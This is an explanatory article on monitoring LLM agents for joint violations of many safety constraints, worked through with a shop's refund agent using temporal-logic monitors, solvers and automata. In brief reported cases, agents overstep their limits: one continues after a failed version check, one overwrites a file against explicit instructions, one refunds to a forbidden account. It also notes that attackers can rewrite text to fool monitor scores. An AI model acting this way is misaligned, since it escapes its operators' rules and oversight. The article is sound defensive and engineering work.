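# Detecting joint violations among many safety constraints on a deployed AI system

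## What a joint violation is

A deployed AI system usually has to respect many safety constraints at once. For example, a customer-service agent, a language model with access to tools such as an order database and a payment system, may have to confirm who the customer is, keep to spending limits, protect personal data and stop payments when someone suspects fraud. Developers commonly write one check per rule. That works for rules about a single action, but some failures, called joint violations, show up only when the constraints are judged together. Methods for finding them come from runtime verification (checking programs against formal rules while they run), software testing, and the statistics of multiple testing, which deals with errors that accumulate across many simultaneous tests.

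The problem remains unsolved in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that runtime monitors for agents offer guarantees only over one step or a short horizon. It also reports that no current system can reliably ensure, at scale, that a series of safe actions adds up to a safe task. Meanwhile, companies bear the risk. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statements.

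### The refund agent

Imagine an online shop whose agent handles refund requests under 20 constraints. Four of them need names:

- the payment promise: the agent eventually pays every request that it accepts;
- the fraud rule: the agent pays nothing on a request after a fraud flag;
- the approval rule: no single refund exceeds $500 without approval;
- the privacy rule: no message contains another customer's data.

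Each of the 20 applies to one run, meaning the handling of one request from start to finish. The shop also limits total refunds across all runs to $10,000 a day.

The other sixteen constraints can be ordinary shop rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent must confirm the customer's identity before it does anything else, and it may send a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account. In the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account instead of the original credit card, even though the rule was in its system prompt. Because stating a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, researchers are interested in checks that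 run outside the model.

### The basic terms

A *constraint* is a condition that the system's behaviour must meet, such as the fraud rule. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and actions so far, for example "request for $80, accept, pay $80, send confirmation". Kamath and colleagues' tool also records the state of the databases at each step, because the original payment method may not appear in the conversation.

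A *monitor* is a program that reads the trace while the system runs and returns a *verdict* on one or more constraints. Alamdari and colleagues use three verdicts. "Satisfied" means that every possible continuation of the trace meets the constraint, "violated" means that none does, and "not yet decided" covers every other case. If the agent pays after a fraud flag, the fraud rule is permanently violated. If the agent has accepted a request but not paid it, the payment promise stays undecided however long the request has waited, since the agent may yet pay. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) studies business processes and splits "undecided" in two, which is possible because these processes eventually end. An undecided constraint either holds for the moment or fails for the moment but can still be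 repaired.

Monitors work on facts such as "paid" or "flagged", but the trace is mostly raw text and tool calls. A *labeller* converts the trace into these facts. For a payment, it only needs to read the tool call. For the privacy rule, it has to judge whether "the parcel for 14 Elm Road" concerns somebody else, and a language model may do that labelling. Alamdari and colleagues tested six language models as labellers in three simulated environments and measured accuracies between 0.77 and 0.99. Accuracy depended more on the environment than on the model.

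Monitors make two kinds of mistakes. A *false alarm* is a report of a violation that did not happen, as when the privacy monitor flags the customer's own office address. A *miss* is a violation that the monitor does not report. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and the miss rate as the share of real violations that raise none. Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most alarms can be false. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 messages leak data and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will raise about 100 false alarms and at most 10 true ones.

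A labeller usually decides yes or no by comparing a score with a threshold, which engineers set using a *calibration set* of labelled past cases. Suppose reviewers have confirmed that 999 past messages are harmless, and the labeller has given each a leak score. If only four of them score as high as a new message or higher, the new message's *p-value* is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. This means that if the new message were also harmless, the chance of a result this extreme would be at most 1 in 200. It is not the probability that the message is harmless. The calculation assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the new message in among the old ones would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A new message template can suddenly break that assumption. Ray adds two less obvious threats: blocking an action changes what the agent tries next, and an attacker can rewrite the text on which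 the score depends.

### Four kinds of joint violation

| Kind | Definition | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Any-violation | The agent breaks at least one constraint in the set | Request for $620; accept; pay $620 without approval |
| Simultaneous violation | The agent breaks two or more named constraints in the same output or run | Request for $700; accept; pay $700 without approval; send a confirmation with another customer's address |
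| Aggregate violation | Every local check passes, but the system breaks a limit on the whole | 30 requests for $400 on one day; accept and pay each: $12,000 |
| Conflict | No permitted continuation satisfies all constraints, though the agent has broken none so far | Request for $80; accept; fraud flag |

The kinds overlap (a simultaneous violation is always an any-violation too), and the reason for keeping them apart is that they need different detectors.

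An any-violation needs the simplest detector. It runs the 20 monitors and combines their verdicts with a logical OR, so the alarm goes off when at least one monitor returns "violated", regardless of which constraint failed or when. The difficulty is that a false alarm from any monitor also sets off the joint alarm, and how fast these false alarms add up depends on how often the monitors err together.

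Combining verdicts with OR discards the information needed to identify a simultaneous violation. Suppose the payment monitor returns a verdict within milliseconds, the privacy monitor checks messages overnight, and the shop keeps daily counts. Three unapproved payments and three leaks on Tuesday could have come from three runs or six. Each verdict therefore needs a run identifier and a time, and someone has to define "together". The basic monitor of Alamdari and colleagues keeps returning "violated" once it has found a breach, while a variant resets itself. Without the reset, if an unapproved payment occurs at step 3 and a leak at step 40, both monitors return "violated" at step 40. That is correct if "together" means in the same run, but not if it means in the same output. The distinction can matter to investigators because two faults in separate runs look like two bugs, whereas both in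 one run might mean that somebody has hijacked the agent.

#### Aggregate violations and the shared total

None of the 20 monitors flags any of the 30 refunds of $400, because each refund is under $500 and each run is in order, so the OR never fires. The first 25 refunds total exactly $10,000, and the 26th breaks the cap. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a purchasing agent makes three purchases of $90, each within a $100 limit, and breaks a daily limit of $250. It argues that better step-by-step monitors cannot help, since the evidence is not present in any single step. The argument is sound, but the paper does not measure how often such failures occur. Its cases are worked illustrations, and most of its authors are at runctrl.ai, a vendor of AI governance. *SafetyDrift* (2026) makes the same point about agents that drift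 into harm, where a checker that looks at each action separately would probably approve them all.

One can treat the daily cap as a twenty-first constraint by giving it a monitor and adding that monitor to the OR. The aggregate violation then becomes an ordinary any-violation. This is more or less what one should do, but the twenty-first monitor needs a total that all runs share, which the other monitors don't need. For an assistant with a cap on transfers to each recipient, Ray describes keeping one counter per recipient and day, and testing before each transfer whether the old total plus the new amount stays within the cap. The day has to come from a trusted clock and be precisely defined. If the shop pays 15 of the refunds just before midnight and 15 just after, the total is $6,000 for each calendar day but $12,000 for any rolling 24-hour window that covers both batches.

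A shared total can also fail when it is correct, because two copies of the agent can read it before either one pays. Suppose the shop has paid 24 refunds of $400, or $9,600, and two copies are each about to pay another. Both read $9,600, calculate that one more refund will bring the total to exactly the $10,000 limit, and pay. The day ends at $10,400. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorization, because the permission was right when the policy engine gave it but wrong by the time the money moved. Locking the whole system would prevent this but would make unrelated refunds wait. Peng and Wu instead propose protecting only the state on which the decision depends, by reserving the amount in advance or checking again just before payment.

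An aggregate can also be a count. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a policy sends any application with three or more material exceptions to a senior underwriter. One application has four. A first program resolves an address mismatch, a second removes an apparent duplicate, and a third classifies a discrepancy as immaterial, so the final check counts only one exception, even though each program stayed within its authority. The refund agent would have the same weakness if another component could merge "duplicate" refunds in the ledger before the cap monitor added them up, so the total should come from the raw payment records. The limit on the whole can also concern fairness. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) constructs a lending system in which every component passes its local check while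 approval rates differ between groups.

#### Conflicts and the future

In the trace "request, accept, fraud flag", no monitor reports a violation. The payment promise is undecided because a later payment would keep it, and the fraud rule is undecided because the agent has paid nothing since the flag. But the agent can no longer satisfy both, since any payment from now on breaks the fraud rule and never paying breaks the promise. To detect this, a detector has to check whether any continuation of the trace satisfies both constraints together.

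De Giacomo and colleagues use two layers of monitors. Each constraint has a local monitor, and a global monitor tracks the conjunction, the single formula that requires all constraints to hold. In their ticket-booking example, a customer who pays must eventually get a ticket, and a customer who cancels can never get one. After "pay, accept the terms, cancel", neither rule has been permanently violated, but the global monitor can immediately report that the two can no longer both hold. Every booking case ends, so there the global monitor only gives an earlier warning. It helps more with the refund agent, because the payment promise has no deadline. If the agent left the flagged case open indefinitely, the promise's separate monitor would never return "violated".

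Whether a trace is a conflict depends on which continuations the shop permits. If a reviewer may withdraw the flag, and the fraud rule allows payment after that, the agent can still satisfy both constraints. If not, somebody must choose which constraint to give up. Alman, Maggi and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management*, assign a numerical penalty to each violation and have the monitor recommend the next steps that keep the total penalty lowest. They illustrate this with a patient who has both a stomach ulcer and a blood clot. The ulcer guideline calls for amoxicillin, the clot guideline calls for warfarin, and a third rule forbids the combination because it can cause bleeding. In their example, the option with the lowest penalty is to switch to another anticoagulant, which violates the clot guideline. Breaking the promise to pay an $80 refund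 would presumably carry a much lower penalty than paying a fraudster, but the shop has to set those penalties beforehand.

### How many combinations there are

The medical case also shows that checking constraints in pairs can miss a conflict. The amoxicillin and warfarin guidelines are compatible with each other, and each is compatible with the rule against combining the two drugs, but all three together conflict.

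Twenty constraints form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Each constraint is either in a subset or out of it, so there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, and adding one more constraint roughly doubles that number. At one test a second, testing each subset once would take about twelve days, and a new version of the model would be a reason to repeat the tests.

Some tasks don't require examining subsets of constraints. Computing the OR takes only 20 verdicts, and checking the daily cap takes only one total. The number of subsets becomes a problem when engineers search for inputs that break particular constraints together, try to find which few constraints are responsible for a conflict, or estimate how often each combination fails. Many subsets will be uninteresting because their constraints concern different actions and different data, but identifying those subsets is a good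 part of the work.

That work starts before deployment with a check of the written constraints for contradictions, which are easier to fix on paper than in a live case. The next step is to build the monitors. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, suits rules like the payment promise, while language models suit rules that exist only as prose. Testers then try to provoke joint failures that nobody has seen yet, and their logs provide data on how often violations coincide and how often the monitors' errors coincide. Engineers use those measurements to set thresholds for all the constraints together, then test the live stream continuously. The shop can say what it has guaranteed, and under which assumptions, only after these steps.

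## Checking the constraint set before deployment

Before building any monitor, the shop's engineers can test the 20 written constraints against one another. Software can do much of this work, but only after someone rewrites each constraint in a form a program can evaluate.

### From written rules to checkable ones

A checkable rule can be a formula in logic, a few lines of code, or a typed rule, which is a template with slots for events and values. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that uses typed rules. Its templates cover common patterns: an event must never happen, must be preceded by another, or must be followed by another. A variable links the events in a rule. In the fraud rule, the variable is the request number, and without it a flag on one customer's request would block payments to everybody.

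The four named rules of the refund agent might come out like this:

| Written rule | Checkable form | What the translator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Payment promise | Every "accept x" has a later "pay x" | Whether there is a deadline |
| Fraud rule | No "pay x" comes after "flag x" | Whether a withdrawn flag still counts |
| Approval rule | Every "pay x" above $500 has an earlier "approve x" | Whether two payments of $300 on one request are a single refund |
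| Privacy rule | No message to customer c contains data about anyone else | What counts as data about a person |

The written rules leave the points in the last column open, so a translator who settles them without asking anyone may check a slightly different rule from the one the shop meant.

Li and colleagues have a language model draft the typed rules. In one case, the written rule covered *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the model dropped "bulk", so the monitor falsely flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. VIGIL rejects a draft that mentions events or values it can't find in the run, but an overly broad rule passes that test because its form is valid.

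Exceptions are also easy to lose when a law is translated into formulas. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) translates four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, for several agents, including a shopping assistant that issues refunds. Its basic formula for the right to erasure forbids any event from disclosing a person's identifier after that person has asked for deletion. The law allows exceptions, for example where another legal duty applies, but developers have to add these to the formula themselves. The translation also determines what counts as an event. If a customer claims to have agreed to marketing yesterday, the monitor records no consent, because only the application's own opt-in mechanism can create a consent event.

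Kahani and colleagues wrote the same policy in Python, in the policy language Rego and in temporal logic, and confirmed that the three versions agreed on every event. This is a good way to catch coding slips, but it can't catch a misreading of the law, which all three versions would share, so someone who knows the original rule still has to read the translation. Translation errors are common even among specialists. When Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues formalised specifications for car components at Bosch, nearly 70% of the problems they raised led to corrections in the requirements and the rest to corrections in the formal version (*Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, 2019).

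### Asking a solver whether the rules can all hold

A *satisfiability solver* is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that no such values exist. Suppose that the shop's 20 constraints include, besides the fraud rule, these two:

- the closing rule: by the end of a run, the agent has either paid the request or refused it;
- the silence rule: the agent never refuses a flagged request, because a refusal would warn a fraudster.

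Let F mean that the fraud team flags the request before any payment, P that the agent pays, and R that the agent refuses. The three rules become:

- closing rule: P or R
- fraud rule: if F, then not P
- silence rule: if F, then not R

The engineer joins the three formulas with "and" and asks the solver for values that satisfy the result. It might return F = false, P = true, R = false, which describes an ordinary request that the agent pays. The set is therefore consistent. But this answer isn't much use, because the solver could simply pick a case without fraud. The engineer has to ask again with F fixed as true, and then only four behaviours remain:

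| Behaviour on a flagged request | Rules broken |
|---|---|
| Pay | Fraud rule |
| Refuse | Silence rule |
| Pay and refuse | Fraud rule and silence rule |
| Neither | Closing rule |

Every row violates at least one rule, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. As in the medical example, any two of the rules are compatible. The agent can satisfy the closing and fraud rules by refusing, the closing and silence rules by paying, and the fraud and silence rules by leaving the request open.

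If the formula with all 20 constraints is unsatisfiable, the engineer still doesn't know which ones clash. To find out, the engineer needs a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, a group of rules that clash but would stop clashing if any one of them were removed. One simple method removes each rule in turn and puts it back only if the remaining rules no longer clash. Suppose the engineer starts with the three rules above and the approval rule. The clash remains without the approval rule, so that rule stays out. Without the closing rule, the agent can leave the request open, so the closing rule goes back, and so do the other two for similar reasons. For 20 constraints, this method takes only 20 further calls to the solver.

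The method finds one clash at a time, so the engineer must repair each one and run the check again. The solver can't determine which rule should be relaxed. In this example, the shop could add handing a request to a human reviewer as a third way to close it, so that flagged requests have a permitted outcome.

Because F must be fixed as true, the engineer also has to choose which situations to test. At a minimum, the engineer should test each condition that triggers a rule, and then the combinations that could plausibly occur together. Some triggers may be impossible. If another constraint banned all refunds above $500, the approval rule would never apply and would therefore pass every consistency check. Langenfeld and colleagues call such a rule *vacuous* and test for it separately. A vacuous rule may just be redundant, or another rule may have disabled it by mistake.

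### Rules that clash only later

The check above treats a request as a single snapshot. When rules involve time, a consistent set can still let a run reach a conflict. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) formally defined this problem in *rt-Inconsistency*. A set of requirements is *real-time inconsistent* if some finite trace satisfies all of them so far, but every continuation violates at least one.

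Their example comes from a car's infrared lamps. After a diagnostic request, the lamps may not stay off for more than 10 seconds. Another requirement keeps them off for 6 seconds after any moment at which the request is active. Suppose the request starts at second 4 and ends at second 10. The lamps must then come on by second 14 under the first requirement, but the other keeps them off until second 16. Up to second 14, the system has violated neither requirement. The two requirements are consistent in the ordinary sense, because both can be met when the request is short.

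The refund agent's conflict between the payment promise and the fraud rule is of this kind. If the agent accepts a request on Monday with a five-day payment deadline, and the fraud team flags the request on Wednesday, the agent breaks no rule until Saturday. A monitor can report the conflict when it arises during a run, while the check by Post and colleagues determines from the rules alone whether it could ever arise.

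The obvious repairs are to delete a rule or weaken one, for example by excusing the payment promise after a flag. Adding rules can also work. In the lamp example, Post and colleagues rule out the troublesome trace by adding two requirements, that the diagnostic request last at most 3 seconds and that it then stay off for at least 10. The equivalent for the shop would be a rule that the fraud team raises every flag before the agent accepts. But that rule binds the fraud team, which can't keep it if a cardholder first reports a stolen card on Wednesday.

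To run the check, Post and colleagues turn each requirement into an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted moves, with clocks that measure how long each state lasts. They combine the automata into one and use a model checker, a program that searches all reachable states, to find out whether the combined system can get stuck. If it can, the model checker returns a trace that leads to that point.

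They tried this on six sets of requirements from Bosch, with 9 to 17 requirements each. Engineers had reviewed all six thoroughly. None was inconsistent in the ordinary sense, but three were real-time inconsistent. To repair one set of ten, the engineers deleted two requirements, changed five and added seven. The sample is small and comes from one company, but it is fairly strong evidence that careful reading misses this kind of error.

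The difficulty is the computing time and memory needed, which depend more on how the rules interact than on how many there are. One set of 10 requirements took over an hour, another of 16 took a few seconds, and a set of 17 exhausted the computer's memory. Langenfeld and colleagues later ran a newer tool on the set of 17 and found a clash in about 20 seconds. Their tool checks small groups of timed requirements, usually pairs, together with the requirements that hold at all times, instead of analysing the whole set at once. This let them process a set of 701 requirements in a little over four hours. Across their Bosch sets, the tool produced about 310 findings, of which the company classed 100 as major, although people had already reviewed the requirements several times.

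Checking rules in pairs misses any clash that only arises when three timed rules are combined. Langenfeld and colleagues expect most clashes to involve only a few rules. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. The shop has only 1,140 triples, so it can probably check those as well.

### Limits that no single rule implies

A solver can only test the rules it receives. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues use the lending system mentioned earlier to argue that if every written constraint concerns one component or one run, the whole system may still be at fault even when each part passes.

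They divide the rules into individual principles, which each component can check for its own decisions, and collective principles, which concern the joint result. Their counterexample has two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy on average, and with the same spread. One group has thin credit files, so the lender's estimates for its members are less certain. Each component calculates a cautious score:

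score = estimate − λ × uncertainty + noise

Here λ is a positive number that sets how heavily the component penalizes uncertainty, and the noise averages zero. The component approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold.

Suppose two applicants have the same estimate, 0.60, with λ at 0.4, the threshold at 0.40, and noise ignored. The uncertainty is 0.30 for the first applicant and 0.65 for the second, who has a thin file. The first scores 0.60 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.48 and gets the loan, while the second scores 0.60 − 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.34 and doesn't. The local monitor checks only that people with the same final score, in the same context, receive the same decision, so every component always passes, even though the two groups have different approval rates. If a collective principle limits that difference, the system can violate it.

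The argument is valid, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call it deliberately modest. It proves that passing local checks does not logically guarantee a good collective result. It doesn't prove that most systems fail this way, or even that a better local check would have failed here. A check that compared applicants with equal *estimates* would have flagged the two people above.

In a simulation that accompanies the proof, 200 components pass all their local checks while the gap in approval rates grows from 5 to 41 percentage points. The 41-point figure deserves little weight because the components are simple formulas programmed to become more averse to uncertainty over time.

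Local rules are sometimes enough to enforce a joint limit. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and gives each its own budget of $1,000 a day, the total can't exceed the $10,000 cap, and no copy needs to track what the others have paid. However, one copy may turn customers away while another has money left. If the shop doesn't want that, it has to write the cap as a twenty-first constraint, which requires a total shared across the copies.

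Writing the cap down also lets the solver test it against the other rules, which can reveal new conflicts. Suppose the agent accepts $70,000 of refunds on one day. With a five-day deadline, it can pay on that day and the next five, but the cap allows only $60,000 over those six days. No sequence of payments satisfies both rules, so the shop must limit what the agent accepts as well as what it pays.

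The shared total also needs a named owner. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list outcomes for which no component or person is accountable as one type of failure, and they propose tracing every collective outcome to a named human role. For the daily cap, that person would decide whether a cancelled refund frees up room, how to convert foreign currencies, and who may raise the limit after Christmas. Without an owner, the payments and customer-service teams could easily each assume that the other is responsible for the total.

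### What goes wrong in real rule sets

Li and colleagues provide some evidence about rules that companies have published. They ran VIGIL on agents using *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that extend what an agent can do. The packages came from vendors such as NVIDIA and Databricks and from open-source catalogues. To keep the tests harmless, the researchers replaced external command-line tools with stand-ins that only logged each call. VIGIL raised 44 alerts in 216 executions, and the researchers confirmed 34 runs as real violations.

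That is about 16% of the runs. It isn't an estimate of how often deployed agents break their rules, because the researchers chose the packages from several categories instead of sampling at random, and the count leaves out any violation VIGIL missed.

Their classification of the causes is more useful here. In some cases the specification was at fault. An NVIDIA workflow for submitting jobs to a GPU cluster had no limit on retries, so after a failed evaluation the agent kept submitting jobs. Each submission was allowed, but the total cost was harmful, which NVIDIA acknowledged as a real concern. A Cloudflare package contained an example that broke the package's own rule about handling secrets.

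In other cases the rule was clear and the agent didn't follow it. A Databricks package required agents to stop if a command-line tool was older than a given version. The agent's check failed to confirm the version, but the agent continued. With a Microsoft package, an agent overwrote a file despite an instruction never to do so.

The two kinds of failure need different repairs. If an agent ignores a clear rule, a monitor can block the offending call, but a fault in the specification needs a new or corrected rule. A solver could in principle have found the Cloudflare clash before deployment if someone had encoded the example along with the rule. It would not have found the missing retry limit, because a set of rules can be consistent even when one is missing.

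The two causes are sometimes hard to tell apart. In a package from the security firm Trail of Bits, an agent ran two software-testing tools with their memory limits on, which can make the tools miss crashes. Li and colleagues class this as a gap in the specification because no document stated the obligation across skills. But the documents for the individual tools told the agent to switch the limits off, so one could just as well blame the agent.

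### Ranking rules that can clash

Sometimes the shop will find a clash between two rules and decide to keep both, in which case it needs to say which matters more. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this, developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority, though some pairs of rules can be left unranked. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, and the scores and priorities together determine which outcomes are better than others. The paper also identifies which changes to a rulebook preserve the constraints already in it, which matters when several people add rules over time.

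With a complete ranking, the better of two outcomes is the one that satisfies the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. Suppose the shop ranks the fraud rule first, the closing rule second and the silence rule third. On a flagged request, paying breaks the first rule, leaving the request open breaks the second, and refusing breaks only the third, so the agent should refuse. If the shop swaps the last two rules, the agent should leave the request open.

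The numerical penalties in the earlier medical example add up, so enough small violations can outweigh a large one. A strict ranking doesn't allow this, so a single payment after a fraud flag counts as worse than warning a thousand fraudsters, even though the shop may not believe that it is.

A more basic objection is that a ranking hides the conflict without removing it. The agent still can't follow all three rules on a flagged request. If the fraud team flags 100 requests a month, the ranking makes the agent break the silence rule 100 times a month. But because the agent always has a best option, it never gets stuck, and nobody has a reason to look at the rules again.

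For a self-driving car this may be unavoidable, since its designers can't rewrite traffic law or local custom. A team that wrote its own rules has less excuse, and should first run the solver on the unranked set and rewrite whatever it can, such as by adding the human reviewer or an explicit exception. An agent that uses an exception has complied, because the exception changes what the rule requires, but an agent that follows a ranking has still broken the lower-ranked rule. The monitor for that rule should keep returning "violated" so the team can count how often this happens.

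## Monitoring all constraints together with temporal logic

Even after the shop repairs its written rules, the fraud team can flag a request that the agent has already accepted. To detect the resulting conflict, a monitor has to track what each rule still requires and check whether the agent can meet all the requirements together. Temporal logic provides a notation for these requirements and a mechanical way to update them after every step.

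### The refund rules as formulas

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) starts from facts that are true or false at each step, such as "pay". It combines them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), and with four operators about time:

- □A ("always"): A holds now and at every later step;
- ◇A ("eventually"): A holds now or at some later step;
- ◯A ("next"): A holds at the next step;
- A U B ("until"): B holds now or later, and A holds at every step before that.

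For a single request, the four named rules look like this:

| Rule | Formula | Final verdicts a monitor can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Payment promise | □(accept → ◇pay) | None |
| Fraud rule | □(flag → □¬pay) | Violated |
| Approval rule | (¬large U approve) ∨ □¬large | Satisfied or violated |
| Privacy rule | □¬leak | Violated |

A payment is "large" if it is above $500. The first half of the approval formula forbids large payments until somebody approves one. But "until" also requires the approval to arrive eventually, so without the second half, a manager would have to approve even an $80 refund. LTL has no arithmetic, so the labeller must determine whether a payment is large. It also has no variables for request numbers, so each open request needs its own copy of the formulas.

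The last column follows from the three verdicts defined earlier. During a run, a monitor can't return "satisfied" for the fraud rule, because the agent could still break it later. It can't return "violated" for the payment promise, because the agent could still pay later. Nor can it return "satisfied" once the agent has paid, because the formula doesn't assume that the agent accepts the request only once, and the agent might accept it again and never pay. Any monitor that watches only the payment promise will therefore always return "not yet decided".

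### Rewriting a formula after each step

Alamdari and colleagues monitor such formulas by *progression*. After each step, they rewrite the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy, which is the *residual*. The rewriting follows a few fixed rules:

| Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|
| A fact, such as pay | True if the labeller reports the fact at this step, otherwise False |
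| ¬A, A ∧ B, A ∨ B | The same combination of the progressed parts |
| ◯A | A |
| □A | (A progressed) ∧ □A |
| ◇A | (A progressed) ∨ ◇A |
| A U B | (B progressed) ∨ ((A progressed) ∧ (A U B)) |

Suppose a manager approves the refund before any large payment. In the approval rule, "approve" becomes True, which makes the first half of the formula, and therefore the whole formula, True. The agent may now make the large payment. If the agent makes the payment before approval, "approve" and "¬large" are both False, so both halves become False and the agent has broken the rule.

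The algorithm is called TRAC, short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. It runs these rewriting rules in a loop:

1. Start with the rule's formula and an empty *witness*, a log of the steps that affected the verdict.
2. Pass the next input to the AI system and collect its output.
3. Have the labeller read the history so far and list the facts that are true now.
4. Progress the formula with those facts.
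5. If the formula has changed, add the step number, input, output, facts and new formula to the witness.
6. Report "violated" if the formula is now False, "satisfied" if it is True, and "not yet decided" otherwise. Then return to step 2.

An auditor can run the same loop on stored logs. Most runtime monitors use automata, but Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because it keeps each rule separate and readable. The witness shows which rule the agent broke and how, and engineers can add or drop a rule without rebuilding the monitor.

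They also prove that TRAC is *sound* if the labeller is perfect, which means that its final verdicts are correct. If it returns "violated", no continuation can satisfy the formula, and if it returns "satisfied", none can violate it. A perfect labeller never reports a false fact or omits a relevant true one, and the language models in their tests did not meet that standard. Soundness also doesn't guarantee that TRAC returns a final verdict whenever one is due.

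### An accepted request and a fraud flag

Suppose the agent accepts an $80 refund at step 1 and the fraud team flags it at step 2. Progression gives these residuals:

| Step | Fact | Payment promise | Fraud rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | □(accept → ◇pay) | □(flag → □¬pay) |
| 1 | accept | ◇pay ∧ □(accept → ◇pay) | □(flag → □¬pay) |
| 2 | flag | ◇pay ∧ □(accept → ◇pay) | □¬pay ∧ □(flag → □¬pay) |

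At step 1, the acceptance adds the obligation ◇pay (eventually pay) to the payment promise. At step 2, the flag adds the prohibition □¬pay (never pay) to the fraud rule. The two residuals now contradict each other, but neither is False by itself, so separate monitors both return "not yet decided".

For several rules, Alamdari and colleagues suggest either progressing each formula separately or joining them all into one conjunction. Joining them seems to solve the problem, but it doesn't. Apart from the two original rules, which progression carries along, the joint residual is:

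◇pay ∧ □¬pay

This is a contradiction, but TRAC only checks whether the formula has become False, and the rewriting rules don't reduce it to False. If nothing happens at the next step, both parts stay as they are. If the agent pays, the prohibition becomes False and TRAC reports a violation, but only after the payment. If the agent never pays, TRAC never reports anything.

A good simplifier would catch this case. □¬pay means the same as ¬◇pay, so a program that rewrites one as the other will find "X and not X" and replace it with False. The same rewrite would miss the contradiction if the promise required a payment followed by a confirmation message. The residual would then contain ◇(pay ∧ ◇confirm), which still contradicts ¬◇pay, but the two parts no longer have the form "X and not X".

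The monitor therefore needs a satisfiability check after progression, in which a solver looks for a continuation that satisfies all the residuals together. If it finds none, although no single rule is violated, the run has reached a conflict. The engineers can then look for a minimal group of conflicting rules as they did before deployment, this time using the residuals from that run.

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that progression is *incomplete*, meaning TRAC can return "not yet decided" when the correct verdict is already "violated" or "satisfied". They cite the view of runtime verification researchers Bauer and Falcone that such cases "seldom occur in real specifications". This is plausible for a single rule, since few people write a contradiction into one sentence. It is much less reassuring for a conjunction of 20 rules from several teams, where the monitor has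 to find hidden contradictions.

#### When to run the check

Checking satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for the finite-trace logic that De Giacomo and colleagues use. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

In practice the shop can skip most of the checks. It only has to repeat a check when a residual changes. It can also skip a check when the remaining rules only forbid actions by the agent, because the agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing more. The four data-protection rules that Kahani and colleagues check at every event only forbid actions, such as processing without consent. A conflict requires at least one outstanding obligation, so for the payment promise the solver only has to run while an accepted request is unpaid.

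The solver reports no conflict if any possible continuation satisfies all the constraints, even one that depends on other people's choices. Suppose the agent has agreed to a $620 refund. The solver finds a continuation in which a manager approves the refund and the agent pays it, so it reports no conflict. But if the manager refuses, the agent can't satisfy all the constraints. A stricter check would determine whether the agent has a strategy that satisfies them whatever other people do, but this is considerably harder to compute.

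#### Why prediction can hide a conflict

Alamdari and colleagues also extend TRAC to prevent violations. Their predictor samples several possible continuations, runs the monitor on each, and estimates the risk as the share that end in a violation. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the system can sample a new output, switch to a safer model, or add a reminder based on the residual to the prompt. In their experiments, this reduced violations by language-model agents and largely preserved task performance.

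When the rules conflict, the same mechanism could make the problem harder to notice. Sampled continuations that pay the flagged request violate the fraud rule, so the system steers the agent away from them. Continuations that do nothing leave both rules undecided, so the system allows them. The customer then waits indefinitely, and no alarm goes off. A shop that uses prediction should run the satisfiability check first and send any conflict to a person.

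### One automaton for all constraints

Engineers can use *coloured automata* to work out the answers before the run instead of calling a solver during it. These automata come from work on business processes by Maggi, Montali and colleagues, in *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic* (2011).

The method first builds a small automaton for each constraint. The payment promise needs two states, "nothing owed" and "payment owed". The fraud rule needs three, "no flag", "flagged" and "paid after flag". Running the two side by side gives 2 × 3 = 6 combined states:

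| Combined state | Payment promise | Fraud rule | Can both still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing owed, no flag | Holds for now | Holds for now | Yes |
| 2. Payment owed, no flag | Fails for now | Holds for now | Yes |
| 3. Nothing owed, flagged | Holds for now | Holds for now | Yes |
| 4. Payment owed, flagged | Fails for now | Holds for now | No |
| 5. Nothing owed, paid after flag | Holds for now | Violated | No |
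| 6. Payment owed, paid after flag | Fails for now | Violated | No |

The two middle columns are the "colours", one label per constraint for each combined state. To fill in the last column, a program first marks every state in which both rules hold (states 1 and 3), then every state from which the run can reach a marked one. State 2 is marked because a payment leads from it to state 1. A payment in state 4 leads to state 5, and no sequence of events leads from either state back to states 1 to 3. State 4 therefore stays unmarked even though neither rule is permanently violated there, so the monitor can report a conflict as soon as the flag arrives.

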